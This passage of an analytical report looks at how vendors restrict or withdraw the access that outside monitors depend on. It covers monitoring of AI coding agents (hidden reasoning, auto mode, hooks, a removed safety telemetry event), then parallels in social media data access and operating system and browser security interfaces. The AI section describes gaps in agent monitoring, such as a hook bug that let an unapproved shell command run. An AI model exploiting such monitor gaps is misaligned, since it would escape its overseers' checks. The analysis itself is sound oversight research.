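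Visible reasoning is a different kind of access because only the vendor can supply it. A monitor can use a model's written reasoning to learn why the agent is trying to run a command, which may not be clear from the command itself. Since releasing o1 in September 2024, OpenAI has withheld its models' raw reasoning and provided summaries instead. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, then moved to summaries with the Claude 4 models that May.

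OpenAI named competitive advantage and user experience among its reasons for hiding its models' full reasoning, and Anthropic named preventing misuse. OpenAI also gave a safety reason. It wanted to check the reasoning for signs of trouble, which works only if the model isn't trained to make that reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show users unpolished text. If the argument is right, hiding the reasoning helps keep it informative. But the benefit goes to OpenAI's own monitors, while outside monitors have to work from a summary and can't check what it leaves out.

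The same loss occurs with coding agents, as the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected contain encrypted reasoning. Even Cursor's hook events for intermediate thoughts depend on the model's vendor, because Cursor can pass on only what the vendor returns when the model comes from another company.

### The vendor's monitor as rival and partner

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review mode use a model to judge the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. These modes do much the same job as an outside monitor, and the vendor can switch them on for every user.

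Anthropic kept extending auto mode after making it the default. On 17 November it made auto mode the starting mode for organisations that use its configuration for American health-privacy law, and for sessions in which an organisation's policy has not loaded. Two days later it extended auto mode to two older models on the large cloud platforms. Administrators can turn auto mode off, and hooks run alongside it, but a company that already has a working check at no extra effort has less reason to buy and maintain a second one.

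Part of the built-in check also runs on Anthropic's servers, where an outside monitor can't run. Before 6 November, when the server could not check a call, operators who had switched off telemetry or sent requests through their own gateway could fall back on a classifier inside the program. Since then, Claude Code asks the user or denies the call unless the operator has chosen to keep the local classifier. The new default is safer, but it also gives these operators a reason to use the server's check, which they can adjust less. Since 16 October they have been able to choose the model behind the local classifier, but that setting does not affect the server's classifier.

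Anthropic lets operators adjust auto mode within limits. According to Anthropic, they can add rules to the built-in list instead of replacing it. On 31 October, it made a built-in rule about the prompts of scheduled tasks permanent, even for operators who supply their own list of permitted actions. This is good for safety because nobody can remove the rule by accident, but it also leaves the final decision about the rule to Anthropic.

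A change of 4 December favours Anthropic's own software more openly. oaoage's *Claude Code v2.1.337* (2026) reports that an administrator's list of permitted tool servers no longer blocks Claude Code's built-in server for Artifacts, the pages that Claude publishes. An operator that assumed its list blocked every server it did not name must now block this one separately. The same release made unattended runs end with an error when auto mode cannot check an action, so the operator's scripts can detect the problem.

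Auto mode also gives outside monitors information they can use to review the vendor's monitor as well as the agent. A hook event fires when auto mode denies a call, and a hook can then tell the model that it may try again, provided the classifier reached a verdict. Since 15 October, exported telemetry has included the classifier's verdict, so an operator can distinguish the classifier's decisions from those of ordinary permission rules.

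Apollo Research presents Watcher as both an alternative and a complement to the two built-in modes, which it praises. Watcher offers one set of rules for several agents and a view across all of an organisation's developers. Apollo also argues that a vendor's monitor may share the blind spots of the vendor's agent. In Apollo's experience, GPT models tend to be too suspicious, and Claude models can be too trusting of their own reasoning. Apollo gives no figures for this, and it sells Watcher, which mixes models, but the argument is sound up to a point, since two models from one company are more likely to make the same mistake. Apollo's claim that developers control the built-in modes is less convincing now that administrators can disable auto mode centrally.

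Apollo is working directly with the teams behind auto mode and auto-review to keep Watcher compatible with both. This gives Apollo a chance to hear of changes early and ask for missing events, which a small company without such contacts may not get. But the arrangement depends on goodwill, because Watcher needs hooks from the companies whose monitors it competes with, and those companies do not need Watcher to ship a new version.

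### Restriction, side effect or neither

Several of these changes were deliberate restrictions, including repricing third-party harnesses, replacing reasoning with summaries and discounting a hook's approvals. Another deliberate restriction affected Code Mode, an experimental mode in which Claude works through scripts that call its tools. Anthropic introduced it on 12 November and a week later stopped running the hooks for user prompts on the scripts' output. In the release notes, Anthropic states that this includes administrators' hooks and names another hook that can remove sensitive text from the output, so it had considered who would lose access and what they could use instead.

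A vendor can deliberately restrict access without targeting outside monitors. Vendors cite cost, misuse, competition and security as reasons, or one can reasonably infer them. Competition should worry an overseer most, because it gives a vendor a lasting motive to reveal less.

The gaps around Monitor, PowerShell and Cursor's question tool look like side effects of fast development. *On Claude Code 2.1.319, one hook's defer erased another hook's ask* (rulestack, 2026) describes another. Two hooks checked the same shell command, and one requested the user's approval, but the other's response cancelled that request and the command ran. In version 2.1.322 the prompt appeared. Repairs like this one, and Cursor's admission of a bug, suggest that the vendors did not want the gaps. They are not proof, since a vendor may also reverse an intended restriction when customers complain, but when nobody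 connected a new tool to old filters, a mistake is the simpler explanation.

Outsiders have no good way to classify some other changes. On 17 April, Anthropic switched from distributing Claude Code as JavaScript to distributing it as a compiled program. Compiled programs are usually harder to inspect, so researchers probably have to do more work to check what the harness does. Anthropic could have had ordinary reasons for the switch, such as improving performance or protecting the code from competitors, but neither is mentioned in the changelog.

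The clearest example is a telemetry event called `claude_code.safety_event`. Anthropic added it on 21 October to report every tool call that a permission rule, auto mode, a safety check, a hook or the sandbox had stopped, sent back or referred to the user. Such a record would be very useful to an overseer. Anthropic stopped sending it on 27 October without giving a reason in the changelog. The event may have been faulty, duplicated other records or revealed more than Anthropic wanted. A monitor built on it would have received its data for less than a week. That same week, Anthropic gave customers a month's warning before removing a faster setting for one of its older models.

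## How social media companies withdrew access to data

For years, researchers and journalists studied Facebook, Twitter and Reddit through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. Between 2015 and 2024, the companies closed, restricted or began charging for many of these APIs. Thousands of people had depended on this access. Anthropic's short-lived safety event is a smaller example of withdrawal, since few people can have built anything on it.

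Such a change can be a withdrawal for some users and not for others. Twitter, now X, still sells data that it once gave academics for free, so its 2023 change raised the price for large companies but ended access for most doctoral students. Outsiders also collect data that companies never offered them, for example by recording the advertisements that appear in a volunteer's browser. A company can stop this by changing its pages, closing accounts or suing. The definition of withdrawal covers all these cases if it names the users who lost access and includes access the company never agreed to.

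### Facebook's interface and Cambridge Analytica

Until 2015, a Facebook app could collect information about its users' friends without the friends' consent. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end this access, and gave existing apps a year to adapt. Before the deadline, a personality quiz had used it to gather data on up to 87 million people, and the data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. After the press revealed the scale of this in March 2018, Facebook restricted its API much further, and some of the new limits took effect the day it announced them. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes the result as a severe blow to social media research, and credits the researcher Deen Freelon with coining the term "post-API age" for the period that followed.

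Facebook gave privacy as its reason for restricting access in both 2015 and 2018. This explains the 2015 change well, since nobody can consent to an app that a friend installs. It explains the 2018 change less completely, because Facebook had already closed the route behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2015, and the new limits also covered public pages, where companies and politicians publish for anyone to read. There is little sign that any particular research finding prompted the restrictions, although critics such as the media scholar Axel Bruns, who called the closures an "APIcalypse", saw them as a fight against critical research. Politicians and the press were blaming Facebook for trusting outsiders with data, and cutting off most outsiders was a quick response. *Unequal Data Access Regimes in Social Media* (Santini, Leal and colleagues, 2026) also traces the restrictions to the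 scandal and concludes that they backfired on independent researchers.

Researchers who lost the API came to rely on CrowdTangle. In Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes as Meta sets a date* (2024), Ulrike Klinger, a professor of digital democracy, says it was the only workable way left to get Facebook data within the company's terms.

### CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle was a free tool that showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram drew the most likes, comments and shares, and how quickly pages were growing. Facebook bought it in 2016 and for several years encouraged outsiders to use it. According to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*, Facebook trained academics and newsrooms to use it and gave it to state election officials before the 2020 US election. Tens of thousands of people had access.

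That same year Kevin Roose, a reporter at the New York Times, set up an automated Twitter account that used CrowdTangle to list the Facebook posts with the most engagement. Right-wing commentators and Fox News regularly led the lists. Facebook objected that engagement, the number of reactions to a post, is a poor measure of reach, the number of people who see it. The objection was reasonable, but outsiders could not test it. Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy* pointed out that only Facebook's staff had the reach data.

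In April 2021, Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team. *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (Roose, 2021) describes this as the outcome of a year-long dispute among executives over how much the company should reveal. Some employees moved to other divisions, and co-founder Brandon Silverman no longer managed the rest day to day. Facebook said it was merging CrowdTangle into its other transparency work (SFist, 2021).

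Meta, formerly Facebook, stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in January 2022. It blamed a staff shortage, according to Reuters' *Meta pauses new users from joining analytics tool CrowdTangle* (2022), although it had disbanded the CrowdTangle team the year before. In February, Meta reportedly began a formal process to close the tool, then held off while the European Union negotiated a law that would require something similar. By that summer, users told AlgorithmWatch in *Facebook’s gutting of CrowdTangle*, the tool had gone 16 months without an update and sometimes barely worked.

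Meta announced on 14 March 2024 that it would close CrowdTangle on 14 August. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit, asked Meta to keep the tool running until January 2025, after the American presidential election, and members of Congress also asked for a delay. Meta kept to its date. It gave more notice than most of the other companies, but it had neglected the tool for three years, and anyone who entered the field after January 2022 had never been able to sign up.

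The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which defends researchers' access to platforms, ran a survey in May 2024 in which 32 of 36 respondents expected CrowdTangle's closure to hinder their work. Iyer (2024), in *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown*, reports that some were considering no longer studying Facebook. Thirty-six self-selected respondents can't represent tens of thousands of users, and they were only predicting harm. A Canadian project that had collected Facebook posts since early 2022 provides stronger evidence. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) records that the project's Facebook data stops on the day CrowdTangle closed and that the gap lasted until at least January 2025. The project replaced its Instagram data by scraping (automatically copying information from web pages), but found Facebook too difficult to scrape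 in time.

### The Meta Content Library

Meta had opened a replacement, the Meta Content Library, in November 2023. It is better than CrowdTangle in some respects. In *New Tools to Support Independent Research*, Clegg promised view counts for posts for the first time, the reach data that Facebook had accused CrowdTangle's users of ignoring. Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta’s New Content Library and Content Library API*, by researchers who tested the library before its release, found that it searched far more public posts than CrowdTangle did.

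Coverage has also grown. At the start of 2024, the API included personal Instagram accounts only if they were verified or had at least 50,000 followers. Meta lowered that threshold to 25,000 in April 2024, to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. A threshold of 25,000 would have excluded about half the posts in an Instagram feed recorded for *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026).

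The table compares CrowdTangle with the library as Meta described it in April 2026.

| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Researchers, journalists and civil society groups, without a formal application until January 2022 | Approved people from universities and non-profits that have research as a core activity |
| Content | A limited selection of public pages and accounts | Most public posts, including those of personal accounts with 100 or more followers |
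| Popularity | Reactions, comments and shares | The same, plus views |
| Taking data away | Users could collect posts on their own computers | Users can download posts from large or verified accounts, and must analyse the rest in a controlled environment |

The controlled environment, known as a clean room, lets researchers run calculations on posts but take away only results such as charts and totals. This protects the people who wrote the posts, some of whom may later delete them. It also makes research slower and harder to check. Social Media Lab's testers could not use their usual software for drawing networks, could retrieve at most 500,000 posts in any seven days, and could not show the underlying data to journal reviewers.

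Researchers can choose between two clean rooms. One is run by SOMAR, a University of Michigan archive, which says it has charged $371 a month since March 2026, plus $1,000 for new users. The other belongs to Meta and is free. Bruns (2026) reports in *Coming to Terms with the Meta Content Library and Its Limitations* that a colleague who used both found Meta's much easier to use, but that it deletes all of a researcher's data on the first day of every month. Long projects therefore have to collect their data again each month, within the limits. Researchers must also keep their code up to date, because in 2025 Meta retired two older versions of the API with about a month's notice each.

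The greatest loss was that fewer people could use the data. Engadget reported that only several hundred researchers had access to the library when CrowdTangle closed. Four of the 11 applicants in the coalition's survey were successful. Commercial news organisations can't apply at all. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* objects that the terms at the time forbade even journalists who qualified from publishing personal data, so they could not name someone they found inciting violence in the library's data. Researchers may publish without Meta's prior approval, and an outside body in France now reviews the applications. These safeguards protect independence, but only for people who are eligible to apply.

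### Why Meta closed CrowdTangle

Meta's explanation changed. In 2021 the company said it was merging teams, in 2022 it said it lacked staff, and in 2024 a spokesperson said researchers had misused CrowdTangle, which "was not designed to measure 'reach'". Clegg went further, saying the tool had been built for a different purpose altogether. Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Engadget that Facebook's own employees had trained academics to use it.

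Critics say that CrowdTangle embarrassed Facebook. *Facebook grants transparency only to help its own image* (Gogarty and Webb, 2021) quotes a former Facebook executive who said colleagues liked the tool "until it became a problem and created press cycles Facebook didn't like". Gogarty and Webb both work for an advocacy group, but the quotation comes from Roose's reporting, as does the account of executives who wanted to publish reach data and lost the argument.

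The design of the replacement gives some support to each side. If Meta had wanted only to hide what was popular on Facebook, it probably would not have added view counts and then opened the library to ever smaller accounts. But concern about accuracy can't explain why Meta excluded commercial newsrooms, because the accuracy of the figures doesn't depend on who uses them. Meta also had a commercial reason, since Fischer, in *Meta to shut off data access to journalists*, describes the closure as part of a broader move away from news. Bad publicity best explains the 2021 breakup, and testimony from inside the company supports that explanation. The closure three years later probably had several causes.

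### Twitter's prices

Twitter gave much less notice. On 2 February 2023 it announced that free access to its API would end on 9 February. It then postponed the change several times, so users had about three months, but they learned of each delay only as it came. Until then, academics could collect about 10 million tweets a month for free.

Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) reproduces a protest letter from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research that lists Twitter's new prices for data. Customers could collect 10,000 tweets for $100 a month, and plans for large organisations cost from $42,000 to $210,000 a month. Twitter had previously sold researchers a live sample of a tenth of all tweets at a low price. The coalition calculated that the most expensive new plan supplied 80% less data for about 400 times the price.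 Twitter later added a plan with a million tweets for $5,000. At that rate, the old free allowance would have cost $50,000 a month. The company also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the datasets they already had, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025).

Researchers lost some data that they could not buy. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) identified advertisements using a field that named the application behind each tweet. Both the field and the researchers' free access disappeared during data collection.

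In its letter, the coalition warned that more than 250 projects were at risk and that at least 76 long-running tools and datasets would end. In September 2023, it surveyed 167 researchers for Reuters, and The Japan Times (2023) reported that they had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies. In a partial breakdown from Mezha.Media, 30 projects were cancelled, 47 slowed down and another 47 continued. Researchers whose work had suffered were probably more likely to respond, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field, but at least 30 projects were cancelled across it.

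*RIP Twitter API* (2024), by Ryan Murtfeldt and three colleagues, counted 33,306 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number published each year grew by about 25% annually until 2022, stalled in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024. Murtfeldt and colleagues assume that much of the research published in 2023 used data from before the change, so the full effect would appear only later. The prices can't explain the whole fall, because many users left Twitter in the same period, which gave researchers another reason to study something else.

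*Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (Hendrix, 2023) reports that Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter the previous autumn, said he wanted to stop abuse by "scammers & opinion manipulators". After complaints, Twitter kept a free tier that could post tweets but not read them. This weakens Musk's explanation, because Twitter charged for the reading access that researchers needed but left posting free, which is easier to abuse. A wish for revenue explains the prices better. There is less evidence that embarrassing research prompted them, since they affected hobbyists and businesses as well as critics.

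X changed its prices again in 2026, replacing fixed subscriptions with a charge for each item. *The Data Transparency Crisis*, by the Rio de Janeiro research laboratory NetLab UFRJ, estimates that the data for a well-known 2018 study of false news, about 14.5 million posts, would cost $72,500, or half a cent per post. The change makes small projects cheaper, since 15,000 posts would cost about $75, where X previously required a $200 subscription. Large projects do not benefit, because X caps these plans at 3 million posts a month, less than a third of what academics once received for free. X still offers free access to what it calls "public utility" apps, according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026).

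### Reddit and the Pushshift archive

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge heavy users of its API, and from July the price was 24 cents per thousand requests. The developer of one popular app for reading Reddit estimated his bill at about $20 million a year and closed the app. Lighter, non-commercial use remained free.

Researchers had often avoided Reddit's own interface by using Pushshift, an independent archive that had copied the site's posts and comments for years and made them easy to search. Reddit cut off Pushshift's access in May 2023, saying the archive had broken Reddit's terms. It later let Pushshift resume service for approved moderators, the volunteers who run Reddit's forums, but not for researchers. People who had downloaded the older data could still use their copies, but researchers following a forum over time had to find another source for new data or end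 their studies in the spring of 2023.

Reddit restricted access to its data because of artificial intelligence. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that the company should not give its data to some of the world's largest businesses for free. Reddit's 2024 deals to license its content to Google and OpenAI support this explanation. Privacy was another reason to restrict Pushshift, which kept posts that users had since deleted. Neither reason required Reddit to exclude academics, since it could have given them access under a contract that banned AI training. But checking who is an academic costs money, and a company that has just discovered the value of its data may not want many copies in circulation. Data used to study extremism can also train a language model, so a company may have this motive even if it does not object to research. Here, too, there is little evidence that embarrassing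 findings influenced the decision.

### Action against independent collection

Researchers can sometimes collect data without the company's interface. The news organisation ProPublica asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. In January 2019, Facebook changed the code of its pages and the extension could no longer read those explanations. Facebook said that it was protecting users from extensions that collect data without authorisation. A malicious extension could do harm by the same method, but the change also removed information that outsiders could not get elsewhere, because Facebook's public archive of political advertisements did not then include targeting information.

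A team at New York University ran a similar project, the Ad Observatory. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020 and disabled their accounts in August 2021. Although the dispute was about unauthorised collection, they also lost their authorised access to CrowdTangle and to Facebook's advertising archive through its API. Facebook said that the project's browser extension gathered information about people who had not consented, and referred to a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator. The researchers replied that the extension collected advertisements and not the volunteers' personal details. Within days, an official at the commission wrote to Facebook that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook's legal reason was therefore wrong, though its concern about privacy may have been sincere.

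AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, counts the Ad Observatory among the projects that Facebook stopped once they published unwelcome results. It includes its own study of Instagram in that list, so it is not a neutral source. The timing fits its account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies notice a project when it publishes.

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the site. X alleged that the centre had scraped its pages and obtained data through another company's account without permission. But it sought damages for lost advertisers, who leave because of what a report says, not how its data was collected. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that it was about punishing the defendants for their speech. X also sued Media Matters, the advocacy group where Gogarty and Webb worked,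 over a report on advertisements that appeared beside extremist posts.

X also sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data and had published no criticism of X, so its objection to scraping was not merely a pretext. But its case against the centre is the clearest evidence of retaliation in this history. That case had an effect well beyond the defendants. Dang reported for Reuters that a majority of the 167 researchers in the coalition's survey feared being sued over their work on X.

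### Interfaces that survived, and customers who paid

Some companies have kept their interfaces open. *Data Not Found* (2026), by NetLab UFRJ with the University of Cambridge, rated access to data on 15 platforms in Brazil, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Only YouTube's and Bluesky's public APIs received the top rating for users' posts, and both received it in all three places. It found that the APIs of X, Telegram and Reddit still worked, with limits. Facebook and Instagram received one of the lowest ratings, "negligible", partly because the index's standards penalise clean rooms.

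It is easy to explain why Bluesky still offers access, since it carries no advertising and runs on an open system designed to make public posts available to anyone. YouTube's owner, Google, sells advertising, trains AI models and has often faced critical research about what YouTube recommends. Google therefore had all the motives that explain the withdrawals elsewhere, yet it kept YouTube's interface available. Those motives make withdrawal more likely but not inevitable.

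Access to one company's data can also vary by region. The index gave Meta its top rating for advertising data in the United Kingdom, where users can export records of all advertisements. In the European Union, Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in late 2025 in response to new rules, and Santini and colleagues report that it also removed past political advertisements from its archive.

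Paying customers often kept access that public-interest users lost. X's large customers could still buy data in bulk, and Reddit's licensees received data that Pushshift no longer could. Meta instead divided users by affiliation. In a letter to American senators, it told people without an academic or non-profit affiliation that they could use Business Suite, its software for advertisers and page owners, or work with other companies. It had already named several paid monitoring services as replacements for CrowdTangle. A newspaper could therefore buy some monitoring of Facebook from those services, but it could not buy access to the Content Library, which a university department could use for free.

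Paying for access does not guarantee stability either. X ended its flat-rate plans in 2026. According to Blotato, a company that sells software for posting to social media, subscribers to the $5,000 plan learned on 14 August that X would begin moving them to the new system after 1 September. They had less than three weeks' notice, compared with five months for users of CrowdTangle, which was free.

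## How operating systems and browsers replaced the access protective software used

The history of antivirus programs, Mac security tools and ad blockers resembles the monitoring of coding agents more closely than the history of data tools does, because protective software has to act before harm occurs. An antivirus program must see another program start and decide whether to stop it before it does any damage, whereas a researcher who loses access to a social media archive can sometimes get the same posts later from another source. Protective software also runs inside another company's product, where a fault in it can slow or crash everything around it. Microsoft, Apple and Google all gave this risk as a reason for changing the access these tools used, and it is a stronger reason than most of those the social media companies gave.

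### Windows and the patched kernel

A program runs either in user mode, where the operating system can shut it down and restart it if it fails, or in kernel mode, where a fault can bring down the whole computer. Geller explains that security companies accept that risk because running in the kernel gives them more visibility, control and speed.

In the early 2000s, many security products worked by patching the Windows kernel. When a program tried to open a file, Windows looked up the address of the right routine in an internal table. A security product could replace that address with the address of its own routine, inspect the request, and then pass it on or block it. Microsoft did not support this technique. Malicious programs also used it to hide themselves and record what people typed. Microsoft's *An Introduction to Kernel Patch Protection* describes this malicious use as the greatest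 risk of patching.

From 2005, 64-bit versions of Windows included Kernel Patch Protection, usually called PatchGuard, which checked the kernel for such changes and halted the computer if it found any. Microsoft did not add it to 32-bit Windows, which nearly everyone still used. eWeek attributes the omission to consideration for companies such as McAfee that had come to rely on patching the kernel.

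The dispute became public in 2006, shortly before the release of Windows Vista and soon after Microsoft had begun selling its own security software. Symantec, then the largest antivirus company, argued that Vista would hinder innovation and put consumers at risk, though not every security company objected. Microsoft warned that working around PatchGuard could crash customers' computers, especially when Microsoft updated PatchGuard, according to Computerworld's *Competitors bicker over Vista security features*.

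PatchGuard still let companies load drivers into the kernel, and a Microsoft executive quoted in Computerwoche's *Microsoft releases first draft of PatchGuard APIs* defined kernel access as "access through documented supported APIs". But the documented interfaces did not yet cover everything that patching the kernel could do. eWeek's *What PatchGuard Really Breaks* judged the loss small because it affected certain protections on a version of Windows that few people ran. The article took more seriously the objection that customers would have to wait for Microsoft to write an interface if a new threat appeared that only patching could stop.

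Symantec took its complaint to the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law. In October 2006 Microsoft agreed to supply interfaces for monitoring the 64-bit kernel, in response to the Commission's concerns, according to a report from the time quoted by Stratechery. McAfee and Symantec both complained that year that they had seen no details, according to Computerwoche's *Security firms wait for Microsoft's PatchGuard response*. *Draft Kernel Patch Protection API Published* (Cherry, 2007) reports that a draft followed in December. The finished interfaces arrived with Vista's first service pack in February 2008, 14 months after businesses could first buy Vista. Symantec had predicted a wait of a year at best. The interfaces let a driver block a program from starting, and let a security product protect itself from tampering by other programs.

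### The CrowdStrike outage and the 2009 undertaking

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Falcon, its monitoring product, part of which runs in the Windows kernel. The file caused Falcon's driver to try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed Windows, in many cases again at every restart. The outage hit 8.5 million computers, grounded flights and made hospitals cancel operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines still needed repair by hand.

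A Microsoft spokesperson then suggested that the European Commission was to blame. *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage* (Armangau, 2024) reports that the spokesperson pointed to a 2009 agreement that gives security companies "the same level of access to Windows that Microsoft gets". Many news reports took this to mean that EU rules had forced Microsoft to keep its kernel open.

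The agreement is a public undertaking that Microsoft (2009) gave to settle competition concerns. Most of it deals with servers, Office file formats and web standards, but paragraph 42 covers security software. It requires Microsoft to document the Windows APIs that its own security products call, and to make them available to other companies' security products. Microsoft's products are defined as Microsoft Security Essentials, Forefront Endpoint Protection 2010 and their successors, which would include today's Microsoft Defender. Microsoft must document and open the APIs by the time it gives outsiders the first stable test version of each Windows release. If publishing an API would create a security risk, Microsoft may instead license it to security companies, royalty-free and on fair terms.

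The undertaking does not mention the kernel. It ties rivals' access to what Microsoft's own products use, so Microsoft could have closed the kernel to all security companies if it had first moved its own product out. But it could not keep Defender in the kernel while withholding the interfaces Defender used from other companies. The spokesperson's description was therefore roughly accurate, but that does not mean that the undertaking required kernel access. The Commission's spokesperson similarly told Armangau that Microsoft was free to choose its business model and adapt its security. Crofts and Hirst (2024) report that in September the EU's top competition enforcer also denied that competition law had made the outage worse.

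Microsoft's position still has some practical merit. Defender relied on the kernel, and no interface outside the kernel could do the same work, so closing the kernel would have meant rebuilding Defender and giving every rival equivalent access. But Microsoft had 15 years to do this. From December 2019 it could also have ended the undertaking with a year's notice, and the Commission said Microsoft had never raised a security concern about the undertaking.

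Internet Governance Project (2024) argues more broadly that the Commission's interoperability policy helped cause the outage by leading Microsoft to build kernel interfaces for outsiders. The article dates this to 2009 and puts Vista's launch after that, which confuses the 2009 undertaking with the 2006 dispute. The 2006 dispute supports its argument better, because the Commission's concerns did help produce those interfaces. But without them, security companies would still have had drivers in the kernel, and a faulty driver can crash Windows whichever interface it uses. According to Stieffatre, in *Microsoft blames European legislation for global computer blackout*, the Commission replied that competition limits such failures because no single company's breakdown reaches everyone. Microsoft's own estimate that the outage affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows,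 partly supports this.

The undertaking is also weaker than the dispute suggested. SCL's *Microsoft and EU Commission Latest* reproduces the Commission's statement that the undertaking "remains informal vis-à-vis the Commission", though private parties can enforce its assurances. On the same day in 2009, the Commission made legally binding a separate promise by Microsoft to offer Windows users a choice of browsers, and in 2013 it fined the company €561 million for breaking that promise. For most of the undertaking, Microsoft offers a warranty that other companies can enforce in court or through arbitration. Paragraph 42 mentions no warranty, so a security company that Microsoft refused an API might find its claim harder to enforce than a maker of office software would.

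### Moving security products out of the Windows kernel

In September 2024 Microsoft met security companies to discuss how their products could do more of their work in user mode. It then announced a private preview of the resulting Windows endpoint security platform for July 2025, open to some members of its Virus Initiative, a programme for antivirus companies. SecurityWeek reports that members must also release updates gradually and watch for problems. This rule addresses the immediate cause of the outage more directly than the new platform does, because CrowdStrike had sent its file to all its customers at once.

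The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, security products can use it from user mode to monitor and block activity involving files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the internal objects that programs use to reach each other. If a product or one of its rules stops Windows from starting properly, recovery mechanisms are meant to restore the system.

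*WESP* (DbgMan, 2026), a pseudonymous researcher's analysis of the software, describes how it works. A Microsoft driver in the kernel turns activity into 45 types of event. The outside security company still decides what to look for, because its product sends the driver all the rules for what is malicious. The driver compares each event with those rules, then notifies the product or blocks the action. Before a product can connect, Windows checks for a particular entitlement and for protected status, which normally requires Microsoft's approval. An established antivirus company can meet these conditions, but a university group with an experimental monitor probably could not.

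By early December 2026, the move had only begun. Sophos and Bitdefender planned their first products on the platform for the last quarter of the year, and CrowdStrike for early 2027. SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI gave dates in the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel protection, so Falcon will apparently keep a component in the kernel, where a faulty update could still crash Windows.

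### Apple's Endpoint Security framework

Apple acted earlier and went further. Mac security tools had used kernel extensions, which are outside code loaded into the kernel, and some relied on functions Apple did not support. A flaw in an extension could crash the Mac or give an attacker control of it. In October 2019, Apple released macOS Catalina with the Endpoint Security framework, which reports events to a program in user mode. A year later, Big Sur stopped loading the older kind of extension by default. Users can still permit some extensions, but on newer Macs they must first lower the computer's security settings.

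The framework has two kinds of event. For a notification, macOS reports that something has happened. For an authorisation, macOS holds an action, such as starting a program or opening a file, until the security tool allows or denies it. macOS shuts down a tool that does not answer by a deadline. An authorisation event resembles a blocking hook in a coding agent, except that the operating system raises it, so a program cannot avoid it by taking a route its developer forgot to cover.

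Monitoring companies gained a documented interface that reports who signed a program and what started it. If their code crashes, the Mac now keeps running. Small developers could write a monitor without learning kernel programming.

Developers lost the ability to watch anything Apple had not included in the framework. Until macOS 15.4 in 2025, for example, the framework did not report changes to an app's permission to use the camera or microphone, so developers had to reconstruct them from system logs. eWeek had recorded the objection in 2006 that outsiders would have to wait for the vendor to write an interface, and in this case they waited more than five years. Apple also decides who may use the framework, because developers need an entitlement from the company to distribute a tool built on it.

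### Chrome and the move to declared rules

Ad and tracker blockers in Google's Chrome depended on an interface called `webRequest`. When a news page requested an image from a tracking company's server, for example, Chrome paused the request and passed the details to the blocker, which ran its own code to determine whether Chrome should cancel, redirect or allow it. The code could take anything into account, including what it had recorded on other pages that day.

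Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions, replaced this with `declarativeNetRequest`. The blocker now gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, such as "block images from this server when another site's page requests them". Chrome checks each request against the list and applies any matching rule itself. Extensions can still observe requests as they happen, but can no longer block them then. A blocker that detects a new tracker by its behaviour can therefore add a rule for the next request, but the request that revealed the tracker has already gone through.

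Google argued that the old interface slowed browsing and exposed everything a person did online to the extension's developer. It reported in 2019 that 42% of the malicious extensions it had found since the start of 2018 used `webRequest`. The privacy argument is sound for a blocker that needs only a list, since it can now work without seeing requests. It is weaker as a defence against malicious extensions, which are still allowed to use `webRequest` to read traffic. The speed argument was weaker still, because Ghostery, which makes a blocker, measured several popular ones in 2019 and found that nearly all took less than a millisecond to process a typical request.

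Google also earns most of its money from advertising, and its parent company lists ad blocking among the risks to its business. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, therefore doubted Google's motives.

The change took almost seven years. Google published its plan in late 2018 and supported the new format from January 2021. It planned to disable old extensions in January 2023 but postponed this. It began disabling them for ordinary users in October 2024 and removed the last exception for businesses in the summer of 2025. Developers won concessions during this time. The first draft allowed each extension 30,000 rules, fewer than popular blockers loaded by default. Google later made that number a guaranteed minimum and added a shared pool of 300,000. It also raised the limit on simple rules that an extension can add while running, from 5,000 to 30,000.

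In 2025, Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos of Goethe University Frankfurt compared the old and new versions of four widely used blockers on advertising-funded websites. They found no statistically significant loss in the blocking of either ads or trackers, and some of the new versions blocked slightly more trackers. This is good evidence that blockers still work in ordinary browsing, although some critics had expected them to stop working. Because the results are averaged over many pages, they are weaker evidence about sites that keep changing their code to defeat blockers. On those sites, a tool that can run its own code has the greatest advantage.

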